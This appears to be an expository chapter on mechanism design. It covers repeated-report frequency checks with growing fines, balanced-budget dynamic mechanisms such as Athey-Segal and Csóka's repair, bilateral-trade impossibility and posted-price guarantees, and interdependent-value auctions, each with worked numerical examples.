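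The fine $J(l)$ for failing on day $l$ has to grow faster than $l$, so that $J(l)/l$ goes to infinity, because Satchidanandan and Dahleh measure a bidder's gain by its long-run daily average. A fine of $J$ on day $l$ lowers the average up to that day by only $J/l$, so occasional fines of a fixed size would eventually have no effect on it. A fine of $l^2$ lowers the average by $l$, which is 100 on day 100 and 10,000 on day 10,000. Under any such rule, a bidder who fails finitely often pays a long-run average fine of zero, and one who keeps failing pays an infinite one.

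### An equilibrium that assumes only solvent rivals

A strategy is *non-bankrupting* if a bidder who uses it has a long-run average gain above minus infinity with probability one, whatever the other bidders do and whatever the true type distributions are. A *dominant strategy non-bankrupting equilibrium* is a set of non-bankrupting strategies, one for each bidder, in which each strategy is a best reply to any non-bankrupting strategies the others use.

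Dominant-strategy truthfulness is stronger because truth must be a best reply to all strategies, including those that bankrupt the bidders who use them, while Nash equilibrium is weaker because each strategy only has to be a best reply to the strategies the others use in equilibrium. Satchidanandan and Dahleh argue that people are more likely to play an equilibrium that asks them to guess less about others, and they consider it a mild assumption that nobody bankrupts himself.

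In this mechanism, only fines can push a bidder's average gain to minus infinity, because values are bounded. Assuming that a rival avoids bankruptcy therefore means assuming that, from some day on, his reports always pass both checks. This excludes a bidder like Ben if he declares a one-in-ten chance of 300 and then claims 300 every day. It allows rivals who lie about their distributions, follow patterns or react to past outcomes, as long as their daily reports fit what they declared.

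### The theorem and its proof

Satchidanandan and Dahleh prove three things about the mechanism:

1. Truthful strategies form a dominant strategy non-bankrupting equilibrium.
2. If adding a bidder never lowers the highest expected welfare, an honest bidder's long-run average gain is never negative, even if others use bankrupting strategies.
3. If everyone is truthful, average welfare equals the maximum $W^*(q)$ with probability one.

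The second part follows from the daily adjustment, which fixes an honest bidder's daily gain at $W^*(q_i,\hat q_{-i})-W^*(\hat q_{-i})$, apart from a finite number of fines. As in the single-stage case, the third part follows because the decision rules are optimal.

For the first part, suppose the others pass the checks and bidder $i$ lies. If she keeps failing, her average gain is minus infinity, so we need only consider lies that pass. In the long run, her reports have the frequencies $\hat q_i$ that she declared, and they are independent of the others' reports, which have the frequencies $\hat q_{-i}$. The daily adjustment averages zero. Her average gain is therefore her true value from the resulting decisions, plus the others' expected welfare according to their declarations, minus $W^*(\hat q_{-i})$, which she cannot influence.

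An organiser who received true reports from bidder $i$ could have produced the same result. She could take the first decision that the false declaration leads to, turn each day's true type into a false one with the same probabilities that the liar uses, and choose the recourse action for the false type. This is one possible plan, and $W^*(q_i,\hat q_{-i})$ is the welfare from the best plan. Hence

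$$U_i(\text{lie})\;\le\;W^*(q_i,\hat q_{-i})-W^*(\hat q_{-i})\;=\;U_i(\text{truth}).$$

The proof for the team mechanism uses the same idea but requires the other bidders to be truthful, whereas here their reports only have to be consistent with their declarations. Most of the remaining work is to extend the argument to strategies that depend on history. Satchidanandan and Dahleh omit one technical step, showing that the frequencies of the others' combined reports converge.

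The checks give Satchidanandan and Dahleh a stronger kind of equilibrium, but they do not make more decision rules possible, since the two-stage VCG payments already support the efficient one. Doval and Smolin (2026), in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, reach a similar conclusion for an infinitely patient agent who faces the same organiser forever. An organiser who monitors the frequency of reports can punish only lies that change it. This helps her if she can't use payments, because she no longer has to make those lies unprofitable in other ways, but they find that it doesn't enlarge the set of allocations she can achieve if she can use them.

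### Batteries and self-reported consumption

The idea of the frequency check goes back to Satchidanandan and Dahleh (2020), *An Efficient and Incentive-Compatible Mechanism for Energy Storage Markets*. In that paper, drivers lend their electric cars' batteries to the grid but don't know a day ahead when they will need to leave.

In their example, the grid needs one unit of energy in the second half of the day. A generator can produce it then for 2, or produce it for nothing in the first half and store it in a car. If the driver leaves early, she takes a charge worth 1 with her and the operator must buy a replacement for 11, a net cost of 10. With a probability $p$ of early departure, storage costs $10p$ on average, so it is worthwhile only if $p$ is below 0.2. A driver with $p=0.21$ who claims 0.19 gains 0.21 on average and raises the total cost from 2 to 2.1. A driver with $p=0.19$ does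 much more harm if she declares this honestly and then leaves early every day. She gains 1 a day, while the cost rises from 1.9 to 10, compared with 2 if the operator had never used the car.

The storage mechanism pays drivers a VCG payment for their declared departure times, charges them for any energy they take beyond the expected amount, and checks only the frequencies of their reports. It doesn't need the independence check because the operator can measure the charge in a departing car. Unlike the mill, which could overstate its costs on the right days, a driver cannot misstate how much energy she took. If she declares that she will stay longer than she can, she has to miss her true departure time on a fixed share of days to pass the check. Satchidanandan and Dahleh prove that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy if drivers lose enough by missing a departure. Under a further condition,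 the only dominant strategy is to report truthfully on almost all days.

Satchidanandan and colleagues apply the later version, with both checks, to demand response, where customers can overstate their normal consumption. A customer's type therefore includes her normal consumption that day. If she would normally use 8 units but reports 10, and the operator tells her to cut 3, she can comply with a meter reading of 7, which is a cut of only 1 unit.

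Under the mechanism, a customer can regularly report 10 only if she has declared 10 to be likely. Declaring it likely raises the demand that the operator plans to serve, and the VCG payment charges her for the increase. Voluntary participation again requires that each customer's presence lower the total cost. This condition is stronger here than for the factory, because each customer also adds her own demand.

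### The simulation against posted prices

Satchidanandan and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers over 1,000 days to compare their mechanism with a posted price, which pays a fixed rebate for each unit saved. The daily shortage was spread evenly between 0 and 100 units. Each customer's cost of cutting $x$ units was $\delta x^2/2$, with $\delta$ drawn each day from the whole numbers 1 to 10, and a reserve generator supplied $x$ units at a cost of $5x^2$. They report that social cost was almost three times as high under the posted price as under their mechanism, even though they assumed the posted-price operator knew every customer's normal consumption.

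The listed parameters imply a much wider gap. A fixed rebate saves about the same total every day, so the reserve must absorb the variation in the shortage, at an average cost of about 4,200 a day. Sharing each day's shortage among the 10,000 customers in the best way would cost less than 1. Both comparisons favour the mechanism, but the factor of three is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The simulation also tests less than the theorem covers. It assumes that all customers report truthfully and calculates the best response to each day's true costs. It has no power plant to book a day ahead, so it doesn't use the declared distributions. It doesn't use the checks either, and the independence check would have been useless with so many customers. With ten types each, the same combination of 9,999 reports would almost never occur twice in 1,000 days. If no combination repeats, the discrepancy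 on day $l$ is at most $1/l$, far below the tolerance.

### What the premises take for granted

The theorem describes a market that runs forever, with bidders who care only about their long-run average. No finite period affects this average, so a bidder loses nothing in it by lying on each of the first 10,000 days. Satchidanandan and Dahleh therefore call a strategy truthful if the declared distribution is true and the share of days with false reports goes to zero. A bidder who lies on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on counts as truthful, although she has told 100 lies by day 10,000. The welfare guarantee also applies only to the long-run average, so it permits any loss over a finite period.

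Independence between bidders is doubtful in electricity markets, where a heatwave affects everyone. Suppose two factories are each busy half the time, but always on the same days. Honest managers would both report "busy" on half the days, instead of the quarter expected under independence. With $g=0.1$, the tolerance falls below this 25-percentage-point gap after about 40 days, and the operator would then fine both firms even though their reports are truthful. In their storage paper, Satchidanandan and Dahleh leave correlated departure times as an open problem.

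The tests can handle distributions that change from day to day, as long as there are finitely many. The operator sorts the days into bins, so that all declared distributions and the demand are the same on every day in a bin, and runs a separate copy of the mechanism for each bin. Each check therefore has less data. If ten drivers each have one distribution for weekdays and another for days off, but work different shifts, there can be up to $2^{10}=1{,}024$ bins. Collecting 100 days of data for each would take at least 280 years.

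No real organiser can impose unlimited fines. A firm can lose only what it owns, and its owners would leave the programme or let the firm fail long before a fine reached 100 million. If fines are capped, a firm that keeps failing the checks has a finite average loss. Its behaviour then doesn't count as bankrupting, so the definition no longer excludes rivals whose reports contradict their declarations.

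Large fines also put honest bidders at risk. With probability one, they fail the test only finitely many times, but their expected fine can still be large. If the fine is $l^2$ and the probability of a false alarm is about $1/l^{1.1}$, the expected fine on day $l$ is about $l^{0.9}$, which grows without limit. The organiser can prevent this by choosing a larger $g$. With $g=2$ the expected fine goes to zero, but the tolerance after 100 days rises from 17 points to 27.

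### What remains over a limited number of days

Suppose $p$ is 0.55 and the market will run for 100 days. If the manager is honest, the operator books the slow plant and the firm earns nothing. If he declares 0.65 and then reports each day's cost truthfully, the operator does not book the plant. The firm gains 5 a day and the operator's average spending rises from 60 to 70, so society loses 5 a day. His reports will differ from his declared probability by about 10 points, and the test still allows a gap of 17 points on the last day, so he will usually pass. Heavier fines would make him exaggerate less, but they would also cost honest firms more after a run of bad luck.

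In general, a manager who declares more than 0.6 gains 1 a day for every point he adds. He can therefore gain at most roughly the last day's tolerance by exaggerating, or about 17 a day over 100 days and 2.3 a day over 10,000 days. Satchidanandan and Dahleh prove no bound of this kind, but economists have studied a closely related mechanism over finite horizons.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) replaces fines with a quota. Suppose two people have to agree on $K$ yes-or-no questions, and each cares either a little or a lot about each one. In a single vote, everybody would claim to care a lot. But if each person may claim to care a lot about only half of the $K$ questions, she does best to save those claims for the questions that matter most to her. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that with such quotas, the participants' average utilities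 approach those under an efficient rule as $K$ grows, without any payments. The proof depends on the rule being efficient, because if a person could gain on average by exchanging her reports between questions, the rule would not have been efficient to begin with.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, calculate how far a quota falls short when $K$ is finite. If bidder $i$ has $m_i$ possible types, there is an equilibrium in which the expected share of wrong decisions is at most

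$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt K}\sum_i(m_i-1)^{3/2}.$$

For one bidder with two types, this is 5% with 100 decisions and 0.5% with 10,000. For a doctor choosing among three medicines for 200 patients, it is 10%. With ten types and 1,000 decisions, it is still 43%.

The number of types matters so much because one mismatch can cause several lies. Suppose a bidder has to report each of the types 1, 2, 3 and 4 once, but her actual types are 1, 1, 2 and 3. She could meet the quota with one lie, by reporting one of the 1s as a 4. But if higher types gain more from higher decisions, she prefers to tell three small lies, reporting one of the 1s as a 2, the 2 as a 3 and the 3 as a 4. Ball and Kattwinkel call this a "cascade of lies". They prove that such a cascade never has to be longer than the number of types minus one, and that no mechanism without payments can improve on the resulting guarantee for all cases.

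Their bound does not directly apply to the daily market. In the quota model, the organiser sets the quota from her own estimate of the type distribution, and bidders know all their types before they report. Satchidanandan and Dahleh need the VCG payment because only the bidders know the distribution. Still, the errors shrink at nearly the same rate in both models, since the tolerance is only slightly wider than $1/\sqrt l$.

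Honest mistakes have much milder consequences under a quota than under growing fines. Ball and Kattwinkel find that if the quota for one of three medicines is one percentage point too low, fewer than 2% of patients get the wrong medicine, provided the doctor has so many patients that chance variation hardly matters. Under growing fines, any fixed error is eventually ruinous. With $g=0.1$ and the narrowest tolerance, a manager who honestly overestimates $p$ by five percentage points can expect to fail the frequency check after about five years, and then to fail it almost every day after that.

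## Balanced budgets and voluntary participation

VCG payments and their multi-stage versions need an organiser who can cover a deficit or keep a surplus. The residents' payments for the bridge fell 40 short of its cost, and the team mechanism, which pays each bidder the others' welfare, needs far larger subsidies. Two friends who share a car, or a buyer and a seller who deal with each other directly, have no such organiser, so their payments must sum to zero. Either person can also usually refuse to take part.

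### Why Groves payments cannot balance

Suppose Anna and Ben share a car, and each values having it for the evening at some amount between 0 and 100. Since any value in this range is possible, efficiency and dominant-strategy truthfulness leave only Groves payments. For two people, these sum to zero only if

$$h_A(\theta_B)+h_B(\theta_A)=\max(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

for every pair of values. If both values are 0, the left side must be 0, and if both are 60, it must be 60. Adding these two conditions gives

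$$h_A(0)+h_B(0)+h_A(60)+h_B(60)=60.$$

But the left side must also be 60 when either friend has a value of 60 and the other has a value of 0. Adding the equations for these two cases gives the same four terms a sum of 120, so no functions $h_A$ and $h_B$ can work.

Green and Laffont proved in the 1970s that when valuations are unrestricted, no mechanism is efficient, dominant-strategy truthful and budget-balanced. This is true even if everyone has to take part. The conflict disappears if someone involved has no private information and can receive the leftover money, like the seller in a second-price auction.

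### A buyer and a seller

A mechanism can balance its budget if truthful bidding only has to be a best reply on average, but some bidders may then prefer not to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller and one buyer trading a single item, with independent private values. They showed that, without an outside subsidy, no mechanism can in general be efficient, Bayesian truthful and voluntary for traders who already know their own values.

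Suppose the seller's cost $c$ of giving up the item and the buyer's value $v$ are both uniform between 0 and 1. Efficiency requires them to trade whenever $v$ exceeds $c$, which produces an average gain of $1/6$. A buyer with value $v$ therefore trades with probability $v$. She could always imitate a buyer with a slightly lower value, and each trade would be worth slightly more to her than to that buyer. To keep her honest, her expected gain has to rise with her value at a rate equal to her probability of trading:

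$$U_B(v)=U_B(0)+\tfrac12v^2.$$

The average of $v^2/2$ is $1/6$. By the same reasoning, the seller's expected gain is $U_S(1)+(1-c)^2/2$, whose second term also averages $1/6$. Voluntary participation requires that neither $U_B(0)$ nor $U_S(1)$ be negative. On average, honest traders must therefore gain at least $1/3$ between them, but trade produces only $1/6$, so someone else has to contribute the other $1/6$. The VCG mechanism needs exactly this subsidy, because the buyer pays $c$ and the seller receives $v$.

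The problem can also arise with only two possible values on each side. In an example from Manea and Maskin (2022), the buyer values the item at 1 or 4, and the seller values it at 3 or at some number between 0 and 1, with equal probabilities. If that number is 0.8, efficient trade produces 1.1 on average. A buyer with value 4 who claims 1 trades half the time and gains 3 more per trade than a buyer whose value is 1, so she must expect a gain of at least 1.5 from bidding truthfully. A seller with value 0.8 who claims 3 also trades half the time and gains 2.2 more per trade than a seller whose value is 3, so he must expect at least 1.1. Averaged over types, the two gains total at least $0.75+0.55=1.3$, which is 0.2 more than trade produces.

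The theorem does not apply if trade is always worthwhile. For example, if the seller's cost is never above 0.4 and the buyer's value is never below 0.6, they can trade at 0.5.

When the values do overlap, the traders have to give up some beneficial trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the best rule for uniform values is to trade only if $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least $1/4$. The average gain is then $9/64$, or 84% of the possible gain.

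### The expected-externality mechanism

Kenneth Arrow, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, published a way to balance the budget in 1979. A Groves payment gives bidder $i$ the value that the others actually receive. The *expected-externality mechanism* instead gives her the value that they would receive on average, given her report:

$$\gamma_i(\hat\theta_i)=\mathbb E_{\theta_{-i}}\Big[\sum_{j\neq i}v_j\big(g(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i});\theta_j\big)\Big].$$

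The other bidders pay bidder $i$'s incentive payment in equal shares. If they report truthfully, her expected gain is expected welfare minus her share of their incentive payments. Her report does not affect that share, so reporting truthfully is her best reply in expectation. The budget balances because every payment goes from one participant to another.

With uniform values, the buyer's report $v$ imposes an expected cost of $v^2/2$ on the seller, and the seller's report $c$ gives the buyer an expected value of $(1-c^2)/2$. The buyer therefore pays the seller

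$$\tfrac12v^2+\tfrac12(1-c^2),$$

even if they don't trade. A buyer who values the item at zero pays $1/3$ on average and gets nothing.

A fixed payment from the seller back to the buyer doesn't affect incentives. If the seller always returns $1/4$, the buyer expects to gain $v^2/2-1/12$ and the seller expects to gain $(1-c)^2/2-1/12$. Buyers with values below about 0.41 and sellers with costs above about 0.59 would still refuse to take part. But if both decide before learning their own value or cost, each expects to gain $1/12$ and is willing to join. The Myerson-Satterthwaite conflict therefore depends on what the buyer and seller know when they decide whether to join.

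### Two periods of trade

The expected-externality mechanism can fail when decisions reveal information before the mechanism ends. Athey and Segal show this with a seller and a buyer who trade twice. Producing a quantity $x$ costs the seller $x^2/(2a)$ in each period. Only he knows his productivity $a$, which lies between 0 and 1. Each unit is worth 1 to the buyer in the first period and $b$ in the second, where $b$ lies between 0 and 2. She learns $b$ only after the first trade. The efficient quantities are $x_1=a$ and $x_2=ab$, ignoring a cap of 1 on each period's quantity.

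At these quantities the seller's total cost is $a(1+b^2)/2$, and the buyer's total value is $a(1+b^2)$. Under the expected-externality mechanism, the buyer pays the seller

$$\tfrac12\mathbb E[a]\,(1+\hat b^2)\;+\;\hat a\,\big(1+\mathbb E[b^2]\big).$$

The first term charges her for the seller's expected cost, and the second gives him the buyer's expected value.

If the buyer had to report before learning anything about $a$, she would be honest. But the first trade has a quantity of $a$, so it tells her exactly how productive the seller is. If she now reports $\hat b$, she receives $a\hat b$ units worth $b$ each, and the part of her payment that depends on her report is $\mathbb E[a]\hat b^2/2$. Her best report is

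$$\hat b=\frac{a}{\mathbb E[a]}\,b.$$

The buyer overstates her value when the seller is more productive than average, because he then sells more and his total costs exceed the costs she pays for. She understates her value when he is less productive than average.

The efficient second-period surplus is $ab^2/2$. If she multiplies her value by $k=a/\mathbb E[a]$, the surplus is

$$ab\cdot kb-\frac{(akb)^2}{2a}=\frac{ab^2}{2}\big[1-(k-1)^2\big],$$

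so her lie destroys the share $(a/\mathbb E[a]-1)^2$ of it. For example, suppose the average productivity is 0.5, this seller's is 0.75 and $b$ is 0.8. The buyer reports 1.2, the quantity rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the surplus falls from 0.24 to 0.18, a loss of 25%. If $a$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the average loss is a third of the expected second-period surplus, again ignoring the cap.

It might seem better to charge the buyer for the seller's actual cost, $\hat a(1+\hat b^2)/2$. She would then report $b$ truthfully whatever the seller has said. But the seller receives this money, and the amount now depends on his own report. With $B=1+\mathbb E[b^2]$, his expected gain is

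$$\hat aB+\tfrac12\hat aB-\frac{\hat a^2}{2a}B,$$

which is largest at $\hat a=1.5a$. The first and last terms alone would make him honest, so it is the buyer's payment that leads him to exaggerate. As long as $1.5a$ does not exceed 1, his lie destroys a quarter of the expected surplus from both periods.

### Paying for changes in expectations

Athey and Segal's solution is to charge the buyer only for the *change* that her report makes in the seller's expected cost. Before she reports, his expected second-period cost is $a\,\mathbb E[b^2]/2$. Afterwards it is $a\hat b^2/2$. She therefore pays

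$$\tfrac12\hat a\big(\hat b^2-\mathbb E[b^2]\big),$$

and receives money if the amount is negative. Her report affects only the first part, which equals the seller's actual cost, so she has the right incentive. If she is honest, the payment averages zero whatever the seller has reported. He can therefore receive it without any reason to lie, and he still gets $\hat a(1+\mathbb E[b^2])$ from her for his own report.

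The same idea works for the item that a seller can hand over today or tomorrow. The item is worth 50 to Ben, and it will be worth 100 to Anna with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. If everybody knows these odds, Ben expects to gain 10 from waiting. If Anna reports tomorrow that the item is worth 100 to her, Ben's expectation falls from 10 to zero, so she pays him 10. If she reports that it is worth nothing, his expectation rises to 50, so he pays her 40. Anna's payments average zero, and Ben ends up with 10 in either case.

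In the general version, the *balanced team mechanism*, each bidder receives an incentive payment for every report, equal to the change the report makes in the others' expected discounted gains. The others pay this amount in equal shares. The proof has two parts. First, bidder $i$'s own incentive payments add up, on average, to her payment from the team mechanism minus a constant, so her incentives stay the same. Second, if the others are honest, their incentive payments average zero whatever she has reported before, so paying her share of them gives her no reason to lie.

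Both parts require independent types, because the organiser must calculate correct expectations about the other bidders even after bidder $i$ has lied. She also needs a publicly known distribution for the first reports as a baseline for measuring the first changes. Balancing the budget weakens the truthfulness guarantee, because honesty is now a best reply only on average over the others' current types.

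### How much patience participation takes

The buyer in the two-period example expects a total gain of zero, whatever $a$ is. Once she knows $b$, her total gain is $a(b^2-\mathbb E[b^2])/2$, which is a loss whenever $b^2$ is below its mean. In that case, she would leave if she could do so without paying.

For a buyer and a seller who trade repeatedly, Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, give an exact condition for efficient trade that is voluntary and needs no subsidy. Let $G$ be the present value of all gains from efficient trade. The condition is

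$$\mathbb E[G]\;\le\;\inf\mathbb E[G\mid\text{buyer's first information}]+\inf\mathbb E[G\mid\text{seller's first information}].$$

To see where it comes from, suppose each trader receives the whole of $G$, as in the team mechanism. The organiser then has to add $\mathbb E[G]$ on average. She can charge entry fees to recover this, but a trader's fee cannot exceed the expected gain of whichever type of that trader expects to gain least. In a single trade with uniform values, that expected gain is zero for both the buyer and the seller, so the fees cannot cover the $1/6$ she adds on average.

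If both traders draw new values every period, even the most pessimistic trader expects to gain from the future. With a discount factor of $\delta$, the condition becomes

$$\frac16\cdot\frac{1}{1-\delta}\;\le\;2\cdot\frac16\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds if $\delta$ is at least $1/2$.

Persistent values make efficient trade harder. Suppose a trader's value stays the same from one period to the next with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise changes to a new uniform draw. Applying the condition to this case gives

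$$\delta\ge\frac{1}{2-\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.9$, the discount factor must be at least 0.91. If values never change, no discount factor below 1 is enough, and the problem reduces to the single-trade case.

Trading more often therefore differs from being more patient. If the traders meet every day instead of every month, they discount the next meeting less, but their values are also less likely to have changed by then. At an interest rate of 5% a year, even very frequent trade is efficient in this model only if each trader's value changes more often than once in twenty years on average.

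Permanent private information is a greater obstacle. A buyer may know from the start that she will never want the good, and a seller may know that he will never be able to supply it at a reasonable cost. Traders of these types expect no gains from future trade either. Skrzypacz and Toikka show that the possibility of such types can make efficient trade impossible however patient the traders are, even if their values are otherwise redrawn every period.

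These conditions concern the decision to join. Athey and Segal also ask when participants would keep making every payment if the only punishment for stopping is that cooperation ends. In addition to private values and independent types, they assume finitely many Markov types and an infinite horizon. Types must converge to the same long-run distribution from any starting point, and average total surplus must be positive. Efficiency is then possible if the discount factor is close enough to 1. Each report changes expectations only temporarily, so the balanced payments stay below a fixed limit, while the value of continued cooperation grows without limit as participants become more patient.

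How patient the traders must be depends on the setting. Athey and Miller study repeated trade in which traders have new values each period and a bank handles the payments. They find that for some distributions of values, exactly efficient trade is possible with zero expected profit for the bank, but only at high discount factors.

### Csóka's objection

Truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the balanced team mechanism, but Csóka argues in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2021) that this equilibrium can be very fragile with three or more participants.

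In his simplest example, a group must decide whether to carry out a project. Blue and Red each gain 4 from it if their type is high and 1 if it is low, and Green loses 6. Nobody else gains or loses, so the project is efficient only if both types are high. Suppose each type is high with probability $1/2$, and Blue and Red report twice, first when they know only this probability and again once they know their types.

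The mechanism charges Blue for the effect of his report on the others, calculated from their *previous* reports. If the project goes ahead and Red's type is high, the others lose $6-4=2$ in total. So whenever Blue raises his reported probability, he pays twice the increase times the probability that Red reported last time. In effect, Blue and Red each buy and sell probability at a price set by the other's previous report.

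Suppose both falsely report zero in the first round. Each sells half a unit of probability at a price of 1 and receives $1/2$. Both prices are now zero, so in the second round both can claim a high type for free. The project always goes ahead. Blue and Red each gain 2.5 from it on average, plus the $1/2$, minus a share of the other's $1/2$. With $n$ participants, this comes to

$$3-\frac{1}{2(n-1)}.$$

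The table shows the expected gains when there are only three participants.

| | Blue | Red | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Zero first, then high | 2.75 | 2.75 | −6.5 | −1 |

Blue and Red can reach this outcome without an agreement. Suppose Blue is honest except that he always claims a high type if Red has just reported zero. This never hurts him, because the price is zero and he benefits from the project whatever his type. It helps him if Red's zero was false and Red then reports a high type. So this strategy weakly dominates honesty. If Red expects Blue to play it, Red can raise his expected gain from 1 to 2 by falsely reporting zero first. Blue then has the same reason to start with a false zero.

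Csóka also constructs a four-round version in which nobody reports a probability of zero before the last round. Honest participants each gain 26 from the project. By misreporting in alternate rounds, Blue can expect an extra 18 in incentive payments and Red an extra 12, before each pays a share of the other's.

This is consistent with Athey and Segal's theorem, because honest reporting is still a best reply when the others report honestly. But each participant has to believe that the others' latest reports are the best available information about them. If Blue has even slightly better information about Red than Red's latest report, he knows whether the price of probability is likely to rise or fall, and can profit from it. Csóka argues that no equilibrium then stays close to honest reporting. The two-period trading example avoids the problem because it has only two participants, who never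 receive news at the same time.

Csóka's repair changes how the organiser processes reports and who pays. She processes reports one at a time, calculating the effect of each from everyone else's latest reports, and averages over all possible orders when reports are simultaneous. If Blue and Red alternate their reports between zero and one together, they now buy and sell at the same price and gain nothing. As for who pays, suppose Blue's report raises Red's expected gain by 15 and lowers Green's by 5. Athey and Segal's rule would divide the net 10 equally among everyone except Blue, whereas under Csóka's rule Red pays 15 and Green receives 5.

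The rule therefore compensates each honest participant exactly for the effect of the others' reports on her, so her expected gain stays the same whatever they do. This also protects against collusion. In the example, Green's expected gain is −1.5 if she is honest, whatever Blue and Red do, so the two of them together can never expect more than the 2 they get by being honest.

The repair still assumes private values and known probabilities for how types change. A participant must also be able to keep any change in her type secret until she reports it. The starting types must be public, which Csóka describes as the one weakness he did not resolve. Participation at the start is then easy to arrange. For example, Blue and Red could each pay Green 0.8 in advance, which would leave everybody with a positive expected gain. But assuming public starting types removes the difficulty in Myerson and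 Satterthwaite's theorem, where traders already have private information when they decide whether to join.

### What a posted price secures

A buyer and a seller can avoid all these complications by giving up full efficiency. Someone who knows the distributions of their values posts a price, and they trade if both accept it. Truthfulness is a dominant strategy for both, neither loses in any outcome, and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

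With uniform values, the best price is $1/2$. The buyer and seller trade a quarter of the time and gain $1/2$ on average when they do, so the expected gain is $1/8$, or 75% of the maximum. Social welfare also includes the seller's value when she keeps the item. By that measure, the posted price achieves $0.625$ out of a possible $0.667$, or 94%.

In *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (September 2026), Lin, Dong and colleagues proved that for any two independent distributions, the best posted price secures more than 73.8% of the highest possible welfare (0.738024 to six digits), and that no larger fraction holds for all distributions. Earlier work had placed the figure between 0.7292 and 0.73805.

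In near-worst cases, the buyer's value is almost always ordinary but has a tiny chance of being enormous, and the seller's cost varies across the ordinary range. A low price excludes high-cost sellers even when the buyer's value is enormous, while a high price lets every seller trade with that rare buyer but excludes buyers with ordinary values.

The guarantee is much weaker for the gains from trade alone. The best price secures at least 54% of the possible gains if they are as large as the seller's average value for the item, 36% if they are a tenth as large, and 26% if they are a hundredth as large. No positive fraction is guaranteed for all distributions.

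Lin and colleagues also proved that no other dominant-strategy truthful mechanism has a better welfare guarantee if participation must be voluntary and the budget must balance in every outcome. All such mechanisms are essentially posted prices, possibly random. As in the one-item auction, a trader's report can affect whether the two trade, but not what that trader pays or receives when they do. Because the budget balances, the buyer pays what the seller receives, so neither report can affect the price. A random price achieves only an average of what fixed prices achieve, so the best fixed price does at least as well.

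Relaxing the requirements can raise the welfare a mechanism guarantees. In the mechanism from *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2026), the buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that must be at least a reserve price. With the right reserve price, this secures 74.6% of the highest possible welfare. Telling the truth is still a dominant strategy for the seller, but the buyer has to know the distribution of the seller's costs to choose the best offer. Lin and colleagues leave open how much welfare a dominant-strategy mechanism could guarantee if the organiser were allowed to keep a surplus.

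## Two assumptions behind the payments: private values and exact optimisation

The payments described so far, from the VCG mechanism to the balanced team mechanism, rely on two assumptions that can both fail. The first is that each bidder's value depends only on her own information, and the second is that the organiser always finds the decision with the highest reported welfare.

### When one bidder knows what a licence is worth to another

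Suppose a government wants to give a drilling licence to whichever of two oil companies will gain more from it. If the field holds $s$ units of oil, the licence is worth $2s-1$ to Anna's company and $3s-6$ to Ben's. Only Anna has tested the field, so only she knows whether $s$ is 4 or 6. *Efficient Dynamic Mechanisms in Environments with Interdependent Valuations* (Liu, 2014) uses these numbers, adapting an example by Dasgupta and Maskin.

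| Oil | Worth to Anna | Worth to Ben | Efficient choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 6 | Anna |
| 6 | 11 | 12 | Ben |

The government has to calculate both values from Anna's report. Under the VCG formula, if she reports 4, she gets the licence and pays 6, the value Ben appears to lose. If she reports 6, Ben gets the licence and she pays nothing. So when the field holds 6 units, a truthful report earns her nothing, while a report of 4 earns her $11-6=5$ and lowers welfare from 12 to 11.

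The team mechanism creates the opposite problem by paying Anna Ben's value. If the field holds 4 units and Anna reports this honestly, she gets a licence worth 7 to her. If she reports 6 units instead, Ben gets the licence and she receives 12, although the licence is worth only 6 to him. With private values, her report could not have changed the figure for Ben's value.

No other payment works either. Let $q$ be the extra amount Anna pays if she wins. She has to accept the licence when it is worth 7 to her, so $q$ can be at most 7, and refuse it when it is worth 11, so $q$ must be at least 11.

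The problem arises because Anna's information matters more to Ben than to her. Each extra unit of oil adds 3 to his value and 2 to hers, so good news about the field makes her want the licence more just when she should give it up. If Ben had done the test instead, the government could charge him 11 for the licence, its value to Anna with 6 units of oil. He would accept when it was worth 12 to him and refuse when it was worth 6. Such payments are called a generalised VCG mechanism. They make honesty an ex post equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, because a bidder who relies on others' information can suffer from their lies. Chung and Ely (2019) add in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* that such auctions have many other equilibria, many of them inefficient.

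### The impossibility result of Jehiel and Moldovanu

The oil example depends on particular numbers, but the problem becomes almost unavoidable when a bidder's information has several parts. Suppose each company has a cost advantage $c$ and a geological reading $g$, and knows only its own. The licence is worth $c_A+g_A+b\,g_B$ to Anna and $c_B+g_B+b\,g_A$ to Ben, where $b$ measures how much each company's reading matters to the other. Anna should win if

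$$c_A+(1-b)\,g_A\;>\;c_B+(1-b)\,g_B.$$

Let $b$ be 0.5, and let Ben's cost advantage and reading both be 20. If Anna has a cost advantage of 30 and a reading of 10, the licence is worth 50 to her and 45 to Ben, so she should win. If she has a cost advantage of 10 and a reading of 30, it is still worth 50 to her but 55 to Ben, so she should lose. But because the licence is worth the same to her in both cases, she will accept the same prices in both. The government could make her indifferent for one total of $c_A+g_A$ and hope that she breaks the tie honestly, but it cannot do this for every total.

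Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proved that when utility is linear in money and bidders' information is statistically independent, an efficient and Bayesian truthful mechanism exists only if the parts of a bidder's information trade off against each other at the same rate in her own value as in the efficient decision. This holds even with no conditions on the budget or on participation. In the example, a unit of $g_A$ counts as much as a unit of $c_A$ for Anna, but only $1-b$ as much for society.

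When information has several parts, this *congruence condition* holds only in special cases, such as private values or certain symmetric settings. If each bidder's information is a single number, the condition requires only that good news for a bidder also strengthen the case for choosing what she wants. Many settings satisfy this, but Anna's test of the oil field does not.

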